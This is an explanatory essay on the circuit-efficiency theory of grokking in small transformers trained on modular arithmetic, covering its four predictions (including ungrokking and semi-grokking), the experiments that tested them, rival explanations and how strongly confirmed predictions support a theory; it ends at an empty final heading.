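# Testing a theory of deep learning by its novel predictions: circuit efficiency and grokking

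## Grokking and the circuit-efficiency theory

Grokking is a delayed kind of learning in neural networks. A network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples but, for a long time, still gets almost all new examples wrong. With further training on the same examples, it learns to answer new ones correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*, after training small networks on tables of arithmetic. They borrowed the name from science fiction.

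Several explanations followed. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that such a network learns two ways of producing the right answers. One memorises, and is learned quickly but is inefficient. The other generalises, and is learned slowly but is efficient. Ordinary training eventually replaces the inefficient one with the efficient one. They then used the theory to predict behaviour that nobody had reported, and looked for it. How much a successful prediction supports the theory depends on what the theory committed them to and how much of it they had assumed.

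### Learning to add modulo 113

The standard example is modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and 113 possible answers. The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input does not show that 50 comes after 49.

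In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the pairs (about 3,800) and held out the other 8,900 or so. Training accuracy, the share of training pairs that the network gets right, soon reached 100%. Test accuracy, the same share for the held-out pairs, stayed low at first and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

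Power and colleagues had seen a longer delay. On division modulo 97, with half of all pairs used for training, their network reached almost perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out pairs. The delay also depended on the amount of data. On one of their tasks, when the training set held between 25 and 30% of the pairs, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together.

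### What training rewards

The network can keep changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy, partly because training does not optimise accuracy directly. For each question, the network produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in the direction that lowers this loss.

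Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 and the other 112 logits are 0. The network answers correctly, but the right answer has a probability of only 57%, and the loss is 0.56. Doubling all the logits leaves the answer unchanged but raises its probability to 99.5% and lowers the loss to 0.005. Varma and colleagues prove that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. The loss never reaches zero, so it can always be lowered further.

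Larger logits generally need larger weights, though, and here a second term comes in. Weight decay is a penalty on the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Writing P for that norm, the total loss is

L = L_x-ent + (α/2)·P²

where L_x-ent is the cross-entropy and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes logits up and the second pushes weights down. Training settles where one more unit of logit would save as much cross-entropy as it costs in penalty.

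Suppose the network contains two circuits that both answer every training question correctly. In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of the network's computation that does an identifiable job, but the theory needs less than that. Shah explained in written answers for Arize AI's *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* that the term mostly signals an assumption that one network can learn several ways of reaching low loss in parallel. If the two circuits' logits add up, the cross-entropy depends only on the total. Shifting a little logit from the circuit that needs more weight to produce it to the other circuit therefore lowers the penalty without changing the cross-entropy. So the total loss can keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%, as parameter norm shifts towards the circuit that produces more logit for its weight, which Varma and colleagues call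 the more efficient one. The loss doesn't depend on unseen examples, so test accuracy rises as a by-product if the more efficient circuit happens to be one that generalises.

The ratio of logit to parameter norm is an imperfect measure of a circuit's efficiency because it changes as the circuit grows stronger. The formal part of the paper therefore compares circuits at the same average logit and counts the one with the smaller parameter norm as more efficient.

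### Three ingredients

According to the theory, grokking occurs when three conditions hold. The task must allow both a generalising circuit and a memorising one. The generalising circuit must be the more efficient of the two. It must also be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would generalise without a delay.

This list draws on *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023), as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. That paper had already modelled grokking with patterns that a network learns at different speeds, including a slow one that generalises well and that the network's "inductive biases" eventually favour. Varma and colleagues replaced this vague preference with efficiency, which an experimenter can measure.

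Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the generalising circuit for modular addition in detail. The network places each number on a circle, as the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to it, and uses trigonometric identities to obtain the angle for a + b. The logit for a candidate answer c is then a sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)), where each frequency ω is a multiple of 2π/113. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. At any single frequency some wrong answer scores about 0.998, but it is a different wrong answer at each frequency, so the right one has clearly the highest sum. The network they studied most closely relied on five frequencies. Removing those from its output reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it slightly.

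The same work supports the claim about speed, because the circuit responsible for grokking formed over thousands of epochs before the seemingly sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the trigonometric frequencies and found three phases. The network memorised until about epoch 1,400. The trigonometric circuit then grew until about epoch 9,400, while test loss barely moved. Test loss fell only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

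### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simple model without a neural network, so that they could put in each ingredient by hand. The generalising circuit is a lookup table that gives the correct answer a logit of 1 on every training and test question. The memorising circuit is a table that gives the correct answer on training questions and a wrong answer with high confidence on test questions. Training adjusts only the weights w_G and w_M, which multiply the two tables before the model adds them together. On a test question the tables favour different answers, and the model gives the answer favoured by the table with the larger weight.

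To model the difference in efficiency, they gave the generalising table a norm of P_G = 1 and the memorising table a norm of P_M = 2 when each has weight 1. In a simple network of κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so by analogy they set the norm of a table with weight w to w^(1/κ) times its norm at weight 1. They chose κ = 1.2, which is not a possible number of layers. By their theorem on the best division of weight, the total loss with these values is lowest when w_G is eight times w_M. If κ were 2 or more, it would be lowest with all the weight on the generalising table.

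To make the two tables learn at different speeds, each weight is defined as the product of two subweights, and gradient descent changes the subweights. The larger one subweight is, the faster the other changes. In both tables the first subweight starts at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising one, so w_G at first grows 40,000 times more slowly than w_M. Growth then accelerates as the subweights get larger.

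The result is a grokking curve. The memorising weight rises quickly, and training loss falls while test loss is high. Around step 2,500 the generalising weight becomes noticeable, replaces the memorising one, and lowers the test loss. The total parameter norm also falls, because producing the same logits now requires a smaller norm.

Varma and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. When they raised P_G from 1 to 4, making the generalising table less efficient than the other, the generalising table never grew and test loss stayed high. When they restored P_G and instead raised the generalising table's starting subweight from 0.005 to 1, so that both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell with training loss, without a delay. The simulation shows that the ingredients are enough to produce the curve, but not that a transformer contains them. Varma and colleagues present it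 as a check on their reasoning and do not claim that it matches the dynamics of real networks.

### Idealised circuits and an unexplained delay

The simulation differs greatly from a real network. In the theory, each circuit has its own parameters and norm, and circuits interact only when their logits are added. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Varma called this "completely unrealistic". Real memorising and generalising circuits share weights. After a network generalises, much of its parameter norm is in the same weights as when it was memorising, far more than would be expected by chance. Real circuits also change in structure, rather than just being scaled up or down by a multiplier. Varma expects families of memorising and generalising circuits, whose members compete with and change into one another.

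The simplification makes one visibly wrong prediction. If one multiplier governs the whole generalising circuit, test accuracy should jump from 0 to 100% when that circuit's logit overtakes the memorising circuit's. Real test accuracy passes through 50% on the way. Varma's explanation is that the real circuit is more confident on some questions than on others, so it overtakes the memorising circuit at different times for different questions. That repair seems harmless. The defence of the idealisation as a whole is that the simple model predicts well despite it, and the experiments have to test that claim.

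The theory also doesn't explain why generalising circuits form slowly. The simulation produces a delay because the researchers set a starting value of 0.005, and Varma told Filan that the slow formation is "very much left unexplained" in the paper. A plausible partial explanation is that a network can memorise one example at a time, and each stored example lowers the loss by itself. A trigonometric circuit has several parts, and each is of little use until the others work, so the gradient towards any of them is weak at first and strengthens as they all improve. This still requires some weak gradient at the start, and the best suggestion Varma had heard was that a randomly initialised network already contains faint versions of the circuits it ends up with.

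Later work suggests that generalising circuits are not always slower to learn than memorising ones. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the two speeds separately in small transformers of many sizes. They counted the epochs a network needed to memorise random answers carrying as much information as the real training set, and the epochs it needed to learn modular division well enough to solve held-out pairs. Small networks generalised first and showed no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise. As the networks grew, memorising sped up more steeply than generalising. Consistent grokking began at sizes that tracked the point where the two speeds were equal, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye concede that some memorising may occur while a network is learning to generalise, so the second measurement may not isolate generalising. The results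 still roughly fit what the simulation with equal speeds would suggest, that grokking does not occur unless generalising is the slower process. They do not establish what determines the speeds. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still treats the length of the delay as an open question and proposes an answer.

### The critical dataset size

The theory's second ingredient, that generalising circuits are more efficient, has so far been an assumption. Varma and colleagues try to derive it from the size of the training set.

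Adding a training example should not make a network trained with weight decay more efficient. If the network trained on the larger set were more efficient, it would also have done better on the smaller set, with similar cross-entropy and a lower weight-decay penalty, so training on the smaller set should have produced it. Efficiency can stay the same if the network trained on the smaller set already gets the extra example right, but otherwise it falls, because fitting the example takes additional parameter norm.

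A generalising circuit gets every new example right, so its efficiency should stay the same as the training set grows. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong until it has stored it, so its efficiency should keep falling. For a tiny training set, say fewer than five examples, storing the answers is surely more efficient than building a circuit for trigonometry. That advantage should shrink with each added example until, at some size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size, D_crit. They expect grokking when the training set is well above this size, and only memorisation when it is well below. Nanda and colleagues had sketched the same crossover in an appendix, in terms of the complexity of the two solutions, and labelled it speculation.

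The argument is attractive but is not a proof. The paper's theorems cover the effect of scaling up logits and the division of weight between circuits of given efficiency, but not the dependence on dataset size, which the paper introduces with "intuitively" and "we hypothesise". The weakest step is from one training set to the next, because it works only if training finds the most efficient solution available. Varma doubts that it does, because different random starting weights lead to circuits of noticeably different efficiency, even on modular addition. The claim can then hold only on average, which is how the paper words it. It is also a guess, though a very reasonable one, that memorising is more efficient than generalising for tiny datasets, and without that assumption the efficiency curves need not cross. They might also cross too late. According to the paper, when a task has few possible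 questions, even the complete set may be too small for generalising to become more efficient.

The argument also doesn't determine D_crit, the dataset size at which the crossing occurs. For addition modulo 113 it could in principle be 50 examples or 5,000, so it has to be measured. The theory does imply how a network should behave on either side of D_crit and close to it. Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this, including that a network that has already grokked will stop generalizing if its training continues on too few examples.

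## Four predictions, how they were derived and what the experiments found

All four predictions are about the state a network reaches if trained for long enough. They follow from comparing the two circuits' efficiency at different dataset sizes, so deriving them doesn't require explaining why the generalising circuit forms slowly.

Varma and colleagues ran their main tests on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer similar to the one that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered. Their transformer has four attention heads and 512 neurons in its hidden layer, and represents each input symbol by 128 numbers. They trained it with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent with weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0 unless they were varying it. Every update used the whole training set, so each epoch was a single update.

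### Efficiency and the amount of data

The first prediction is that memorising circuits become less efficient as the training set grows, while generalising circuits do not. The derivation of D_crit assumes this. If measurements had shown that the efficiency of memorising networks stayed flat, or that the efficiency of generalising networks fell just as fast, there would have been no reason to expect the two efficiencies to cross, and the other three predictions would have had no basis.

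An ordinary grokking network may contain both circuits, which makes their norms hard to measure separately. Varma and colleagues therefore trained networks that should contain only one. To get a network that only memorises, they replaced the answers in the training set with random ones. No rule connects random answers to the questions, so they attributed the network's whole parameter norm to memorisation.

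To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric circuit produced nearly all of the output. A network's logits for every combination of question and answer form a list of about 1.44 million numbers. The trigonometric circuit can only produce lists that are sums of 56 cosine patterns, one for each distinct frequency. They required these patterns to account for more than 95% of the list's size, measured in the same way as parameter norm.

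They repeated the training with different dataset sizes, weight decays and random seeds (the seed fixes the starting weights), and compared runs that ended with similar logits for the right answer. The parameter norm rose with dataset size among memorising networks but stayed flat among generalising ones. At the extremes, memorising networks could also be more efficient than generalising ones, as the theory requires for their efficiencies to cross.

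The results varied considerably with the random seed. Among the generalising networks, a larger norm appeared to go with larger logits only across runs that shared a seed and dataset size and differed in weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that networks that settle on different frequencies differ in efficiency. The evidence also has a gap, because the generalising networks were trained on large datasets and the flat line has to be extrapolated down to the sizes where the crossing should occur.

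These measurements give an estimate of D_crit. In his written answers for Arize AI, Shah said that the generalising networks usually had parameter norms of 27 to 33, and that memorising networks reached such norms at 500 to 1,000 examples. D_crit should therefore lie within that range of dataset sizes, which is about 4 to 8% of all possible questions.

### Ungrokking

The theory predicts that grokking can be reversed. Suppose a network has grokked, and training then continues on only a few hundred of the examples it already answers correctly. According to the theory, memorising is now the more efficient way to produce those answers. Even though the network makes no mistakes on these examples, training can lower the total loss by shifting logit from the generalising circuit back to a memorising one. Test accuracy should then collapse while training accuracy stays at 100%.

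The theory also predicts that final test accuracy should stay high when a grokked network is trained further on subsets larger than D_crit, and fall steeply around that size. The prediction would have failed if the network had kept its test accuracy after training on a tiny subset, or lost it gradually as the subset shrank.

A third prediction is that the strength of weight decay should not change D_crit. Some weight decay has to be present, since otherwise nothing in the theory favours the more efficient circuit. But D_crit depends only on which circuit needs less norm for the same logit, and doubling the penalty doubles it for both. The prediction could have failed, because stronger weight decay leaves a network with smaller logits. If memorising had needed relatively little norm for small logits and relatively more for large ones, D_crit would have changed.

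To test both predictions, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions, continued training on only a subset, and measured final test accuracy on the remaining questions, which the networks had already seen in the first stage. One sweep covered seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, each about a quarter larger than the one before, with ten seeds at each size. On small subsets the networks ungrokked, ending with poor test accuracy but no loss of training accuracy. On some intermediate subsets they settled at middling test accuracy.

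Varma and colleagues plotted final test accuracy against subset size for several strengths of weight decay. Each curve dropped steeply, though not all at once, from high accuracy to nearly zero, and the curves almost coincided. Among networks with similar parameter norms, accuracy changed smoothly with subset size.

They also split the ungrokked networks' output into its trigonometric part and a remainder, which they took to come from memorising. The ratio between the two parts' logits for the right answer rose steadily with subset size, over six orders of magnitude. The split is crude because both circuits favour the right answer on training questions, so the trigonometric part tends to absorb some of what the memorising circuit contributes. The finding that the ratio rose steadily is probably more reliable than the measured size of the rise.

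The predictions held up slightly less well on nine further tasks, which included other modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. Ungrokking was common, often reducing test accuracy to nearly 0%. But the transition point was independent of weight decay on only most of the tasks. Varma and colleagues do not explain the exceptions. Some runs may not have finished, because they stopped the second stage on these tasks after 100,000 steps. Weaker weight decay should slow ungrokking, even if the final result is the same. Varma told Filan that he was fairly sure he remembered seeing such a slowdown, though the paper does not report it.

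The theory implies that ungrokking has a sharp transition at some dataset size and that weight decay does not move it, but the location has to come from measurement. In the same interview, Varma first said that the theory could predict the exact size, then agreed that it could not when Filan questioned this. The measured efficiencies give a D_crit of 500 to 1,000 examples. This agrees fairly well with the ungrokking experiments, in which the runs that ended near 70% test accuracy had about 800 to 1,000 examples.

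### Semi-grokking

The fourth prediction concerns a newly initialised network trained on a dataset close to D_crit in size, where neither circuit has much of an advantage. The network might end up with one circuit or a mixture of the two. Which outcome has the lower loss depends on how fast a circuit's logits grow as its weights grow.

In the simulation with two lookup tables, the number κ describes this growth, and a circuit with weight w has norm w^(1/κ)·P, where P is its norm at weight 1. For any fixed total weight w_G + w_M, the best division is the one that minimises the weight-decay penalty, which is proportional to

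w_G^(2/κ)·P_G² + w_M^(2/κ)·P_M²

If two equally efficient circuits have P_G = P_M = 1 and a total weight of 1, giving all the weight to one circuit incurs a penalty of 1. Splitting it equally incurs a penalty of 2·(1/2)^(2/κ), which is 0.5 if κ = 1 but 1.41 if κ = 4. The two penalties are equal at κ = 2, so a mixture is best below that threshold and a single circuit is best above it. Filan compared this to investing money, where diminishing returns favor spreading it across options and increasing returns favor putting it all into the best one.

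When κ is below 2 and the circuits differ in efficiency, the penalty is lowest where moving a little weight from one circuit to the other no longer saves anything. Setting the two derivatives equal gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation uses κ = 1.2 and P_M = 2P_G, so the exponent is 3 and the ratio is 2³, or 8 to 1. The penalty for that mixture is about 8% lower than for the generalising circuit alone. At D_crit the two norms are equal, so the weights are equal too. The prediction about weight decay follows because the weight-decay constant α multiplies both terms of the penalty and cancels out of the ratio.

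The formula also implies that networks still memorise a little even when trained on large datasets. Varma told Filan that this should leave a small gap between training and test performance, and that such a gap does exist.

If a mixture forms, Varma and colleagues expect semi-grokking. The network would memorise first, as usual, and test accuracy would rise much later, but only to a middling level. This prediction also relies on an assumption that isn't in the algebra, that the balance between the circuits differs from question to question, which they believe is true of real networks.

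The theory does not determine κ, so it allows semi-grokking but does not require it, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. If every network had either grokked completely or not at all, they could have concluded that κ was 2 or more and kept the rest of the theory. Counting layers would have suggested that outcome, since the signal in a one-layer transformer passes through more than two weight matrices in succession. The experiment could therefore reveal something new about networks near D_crit, but it was unlikely to refute the theory.

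The semi-grokking experiment was also the hardest to run. The time a network takes to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and D_crit, the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, is well below the smallest size at which anyone had demonstrated grokking on the task. The random seed affects the efficiency of both circuits, so D_crit varies from run to run. Accuracy also changes sharply with the balance between the circuits, so even a slight imbalance produces a network that generalises almost completely or hardly at all.

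Varma and colleagues responded by training many networks on datasets somewhat larger than their estimate of D_crit. They hoped that a few would, by chance, have an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, making the two circuits about equally efficient. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. The example they present in most detail finished with a test accuracy of 83%.

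Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, and then generalised completely. In one run with 1,532 examples, which Varma and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. It then rose to 100%, just as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn.

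These temporary plateaus make the six clear cases harder to interpret, because the prediction is about where training ends, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have grokked fully with more time. The results show that a network can stay between memorising and generalising for a very long time, but they do not establish that it would stay there permanently. The ungrokking runs that settled at middling accuracy help here because they started from networks that already generalised and reached the balance much faster.

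The paper also reports two oddities in its 83% run. Test accuracy spiked several times before settling, and training loss kept fluctuating. Shah later said the spikes probably came from a bug in the plotting code. He had no specific hypothesis about the fluctuating loss, but suggested that noise might make training switch between two circuits of similar efficiency.

### Numbers that did not fit

D_crit depends on whether training starts from random weights or from a network that has already grokked, so it is not a fixed property of the task and the type of network. One run from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

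Their data suggest that the lower of the two figures is closer to the theoretical crossing. When they compared training runs on the same small datasets, those that started from a grokked network always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch was missing better solutions. The theory compares the best available circuits, so the lower figure is probably the fairer test of it. It is also the figure that agrees with the measured efficiencies. But the theory's predictions for an ordinary training run can be off by a factor of two or more.

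Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also trained networks from scratch in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers of several widths on the same task, using 2,000 to 4,000 examples and 11 seeds for each combination of width and dataset size. At a width of 64, half that of Varma and colleagues' network, the paper reports semi-grokking between 2,000 and 3,000 examples and puts the critical dataset size at about 3,000. At a width of 32, a network needed about 4,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly.

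The critical size thus fell as networks grew, so 2,000 examples seems plausible for a network of width 128 trained from scratch. But Huang and colleagues inferred the critical size from test accuracy and did not measure the efficiency of either circuit, so their figures give little evidence of where the efficiencies cross. They also averaged accuracy over seeds, so a middling average could come from a mix of networks that grokked and networks that did not. They do, however, show a single run whose accuracy paused at several intermediate levels.

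A more basic quantitative guess also failed. The simulation assumes that logits grow as a fixed power κ of the parameter norm, and the team had originally expected this to hold in real circuits too. Shah later wrote that nearly all the team's evidence, including the efficiency measurements, seemed to falsify it. He allowed that the measurements might be at fault, since a network trained on random answers may not memorise in the same way as one that is about to grok. But without a reliable relation between norm and logits, nobody can calculate from the theory how much a network near D_crit will memorise, or whether it should semi-grok.

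## How strongly the confirmed predictions support the theory

Varma and colleagues wrote that they had significant confidence in their explanation of grokking because they knew of no other that had made and confirmed "such surprising advance predictions". This reasoning relies on an old and disputed principle, that a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it was built to fit. The amount of support also depends on what competing explanations implied about the same experiments and on how easily the theory could have failed.

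### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers call the principle predictivism, and they call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) supports predictivism with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads for the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction of heads far more, because 99 correct predictions are much less likely to come from luck than from a reliable method.

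*Prediction versus Accommodation* (Eric Christian Barnes, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) traces the dispute from the nineteenth century onwards. Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by whether their successive theories predicted unexpected facts that were later confirmed. But John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons make it more credible while the order of events adds nothing.

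Many philosophers now defend only a weaker claim, that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit. For Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, that merit is the absence of overfitting. A theorist can adjust a theory to match the noise in data only after seeing that data. But if two people propose the same theory, Hitchcock and Sober see no reason to trust it more when it comes from the one who predicted the data.

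John Worrall looks instead at a theory's free parameters, the values that its core idea leaves open. Assuming that light is a wave, a physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bands of light and dark in a two-slit experiment. Used that way, the bands give no reason to believe that light is a wave, but a different experiment whose result agrees with the calculated wavelength does.

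Readers can apply these weaker tests to circuit efficiency because the theory is short. Its derivation of ungrokking uses no facts about what happens when a grokked network loses most of its training examples, so on Worrall's view the result would support the theory even if someone on the team had already seen a network ungrok. The theory also implies that grokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker, but Varma told Filan that this was a "retrodiction", since Power and colleagues had already found it.

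Outsiders have to take it largely on trust that the predictions came before the experiments, because the paper calls them advance predictions but doesn't date them. It says the team used measurements of both circuits during ordinary grokking to help form its working theory. The order is clearest for semi-grokking, where the team chose dataset sizes using an existing estimate of D_crit. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field* (2013), discuss a scientist who passes off an accommodated result as a prediction, and suggest that we object because she claims more support than she has. Nothing suggests that this happened here.

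Selection is a more practical worry, because the four successes are not the theory's whole record. Shah wrote that the team had also tried some quantitative predictions, which "fell pretty flat". If a team tries many predictions and its paper features the ones that worked, each success is weaker evidence for the theory. The problem seems limited here, because the main effects were large and ungrokking also appeared on other tasks.

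### What the rival explanations implied

When Varma and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked which other theories could have made the same four predictions, since only "relative likelihoods" matter. In Bayesian terms, an observation changes the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Shah disagreed with the view of science behind the question. He replied that people with limited time and computing power work with partial hypotheses, which make predictions about a few questions and "shrug" at the rest. The commenter thought that a theory of grokking should receive some penalty for shrugging at a related phenomenon, unless the theory's details were still being worked out. Shah answered that this exception was what he had meant by a shrug, and agreed that it was useful to know which theories made any prediction.

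The two positions are more similar than they seem. If a theory makes no prediction about an experiment, its supporters still have some expectation about the result from general knowledge. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that circuit efficiency and a rival theory are equally credible at first, and that ungrokking has a 90% probability if circuit efficiency is true.

| What the rival implies about ungrokking | Probability of ungrokking if the rival is true | Odds for circuit efficiency after ungrokking |
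|---|---|---|
| It should not happen | 5% | 18 to 1 |
| Nothing, and general knowledge makes it surprising | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| Nothing, and general knowledge makes it likely | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |

A confirmed prediction is strong evidence against a rival theory that implied the opposite, but against a rival that predicted neither outcome, it counts only to the extent that the result was otherwise surprising. If networks had failed to ungrok, that would have counted against the theory, moving the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of the rival that predicted neither outcome and under which ungrokking had a 30% chance. The calculation assumes that only one of the two theories can be true, but some explanations of grokking are compatible.

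Shah went through the main explanations. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) attributes generalisation to learning a good representation, an internal arrangement of the inputs suited to the task. Shah thought that this account did not address efficiency or semi-grokking but implied that ungrokking should not happen, because a grokked network already has a good representation. Varma was milder in the interview with Filan, calling the account "a little bit incompatible" with ungrokking.

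The milder verdict seems fairer. *Towards Understanding Grokking* already included a critical training set size, the least data that can determine a good representation. Below that size, other representations fit the remaining examples equally well, so the account allows a network to abandon the one it has. It doesn't explain why the network would do so, whereas circuit efficiency attributes the switch to a change in efficiency. This makes the rival account closer to incomplete than to refuted. It may also help explain why generalising circuits form slowly, which circuit efficiency doesn't explain. Researchers are still working on that question, as in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026).

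Another explanation concerns the size of the weights at the start of training. According to *Omnigrok* (2023), a network with very large initial weights memorises quickly, but generalises only after regularisation has slowly reduced the weights to a suitable range. *Omnigrok* claims to explain how grokking depends on data size and weight decay, so Shah went a little too far in saying that this explanation doesn't address any of the four predictions. But it gives no obvious reason why a grokked network, whose weights have already shrunk, should stop generalising when training examples are removed. Varma and colleagues see no conflict between the two theories. Large initial weights may be one cause of slow generalisation, in which case confirming one theory would not weaken the other.

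Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss, could be responsible for grokking. Shah seems right that this proposal has no implications for any of the four predictions. A more direct objection to it is that most of Varma and colleagues' experiments showed no slingshots.

The random-walk explanation comes from Beren Millidge's blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022). It holds that after a network memorises the training data, the noise of gradient descent moves it among the many weight settings that fit the data until it reaches a region that generalises. Shah argued that this conflicts with the results whether or not the network can leave that region again. If it can, it should eventually ungrok without any change in the data, but it did not do so even in runs much longer than the time to grok. If it can't, neither ungrokking nor semi-grokking should happen.

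A defender could escape the dilemma by drawing on *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), where Millidge admits that the original post had not explained why networks stay generalised. He suggests that they drift towards regions of low curvature, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that these regions generalise better and take up far more volume. Removing training examples admits many more memorising solutions, so these might come to take up more volume than the generalising ones, and the network might drift away from generalising. Millidge did not derive this, but the account could easily accommodate it. A worse problem for the account is that Varma and colleagues computed every update from the whole training set, which removes the random sampling of examples, the usual source of noise in gradient descent. The idea is still in use, and Kozyrev models grokking as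 Brownian motion in *How to explain grokking* (2024).

Rival explanations published after the paper are harder to rule out. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that, with extremely small learning rates and weight decay, a network that has fitted its training data then reduces its parameter norm while still fitting the data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derive a similar slow drift, which begins after a time inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. In such accounts, weaker weight decay mainly delays the drift, while the training set determines which low-norm solutions are available. They could plausibly explain both ungrokking and its independence of weight decay without dividing the network into two circuits. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the general idea that weight decay selects low-norm solutions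 than to the two-circuit theory.

### Is ungrokking just catastrophic forgetting?

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new. Researchers have studied this as catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s, and Varma told Filan that reviewers kept asking how ungrokking was any different. The objection makes the mere occurrence of ungrokking considerably weaker evidence for circuit efficiency, because anyone who knew how readily networks forget might have expected a network to get worse at questions it was no longer trained on. In the illustrative calculation, this raises the probability of ungrokking under a rival theory that doesn't address it from 30% to 60%, which halves the support for circuit efficiency.

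Varma and colleagues replied that their predictions were more specific. Catastrophic forgetting typically involves training on new examples, which can change the weights in ways that favour different answers. Their experiment only removed examples, and the trigonometric circuit still answers all the remaining ones, so it should not weaken merely from disuse.

Varma et al. also predicted a sharp transition, whereas they would expect ordinary forgetting to increase smoothly as the dataset shrinks. Accuracy did fall steeply in the experiments, but it was intermediate at some dataset sizes, so the result differs from ordinary forgetting only in degree. The result on weight decay is stronger evidence for the theory. If weight decay simply wore away skills that training no longer maintained, stronger decay should presumably do more damage, but on modular addition its strength made almost no difference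 to final accuracy.

The reply treats ungrokking as a special case of forgetting but does not explain forgetting in general. Filan asked whether the theory would account for elastic weight consolidation, which protects old skills by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for them. Varma thought it did not do so directly. The method seems to assume that different skills occupy different weights, and the theory does not specify where in the network its circuits are.

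### Four tests of unequal severity

Deborah Mayo, another philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. By this standard, the prediction about weight decay probably provided the best test of the four. The theory implied that increasing weight decay would not change how much data a network needs to keep generalising, and the results mostly agreed. A natural guess would have been that more weight decay lets a network keep generalising on less data, since weight decay is known to help networks generalise.

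The prediction of ungrokking with a steep transition was also a fairly severe test, even allowing for catastrophic forgetting. The transition occurred roughly at the D_crit estimated from the efficiency measurements. This match adds some support, like Worrall's second experiment on light, because the estimate didn't use the ungrokking runs.

The efficiency measurements were a weaker test. Half of the prediction was almost certain to hold, because on almost any theory a network should need larger weights to store more random answers. The other half, that the weight norm of generalising networks would stay flat as the training set grew, was less certain in advance. But Varma and colleagues kept only networks in which the trigonometric circuit dominated, and such networks would probably have had similar norms anyway.

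Semi-grokking was the least severe test, because the theory allowed it without requiring it. In Worrall's terms, observing it mostly helps to set the free parameter κ and gives little support to the core idea. It would favor the theory more strongly over a rival that ruled out middling accuracy, but no rival on Shah's list clearly does.

The tests also overlap. Four independent results that each favoured the theory by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 81 to 1. But ungrokking is largely what one would expect once one knows that the efficiencies cross and that weight decay favours efficient circuits, so the combined support must be well below 81 to 1.

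### Where the idea came from

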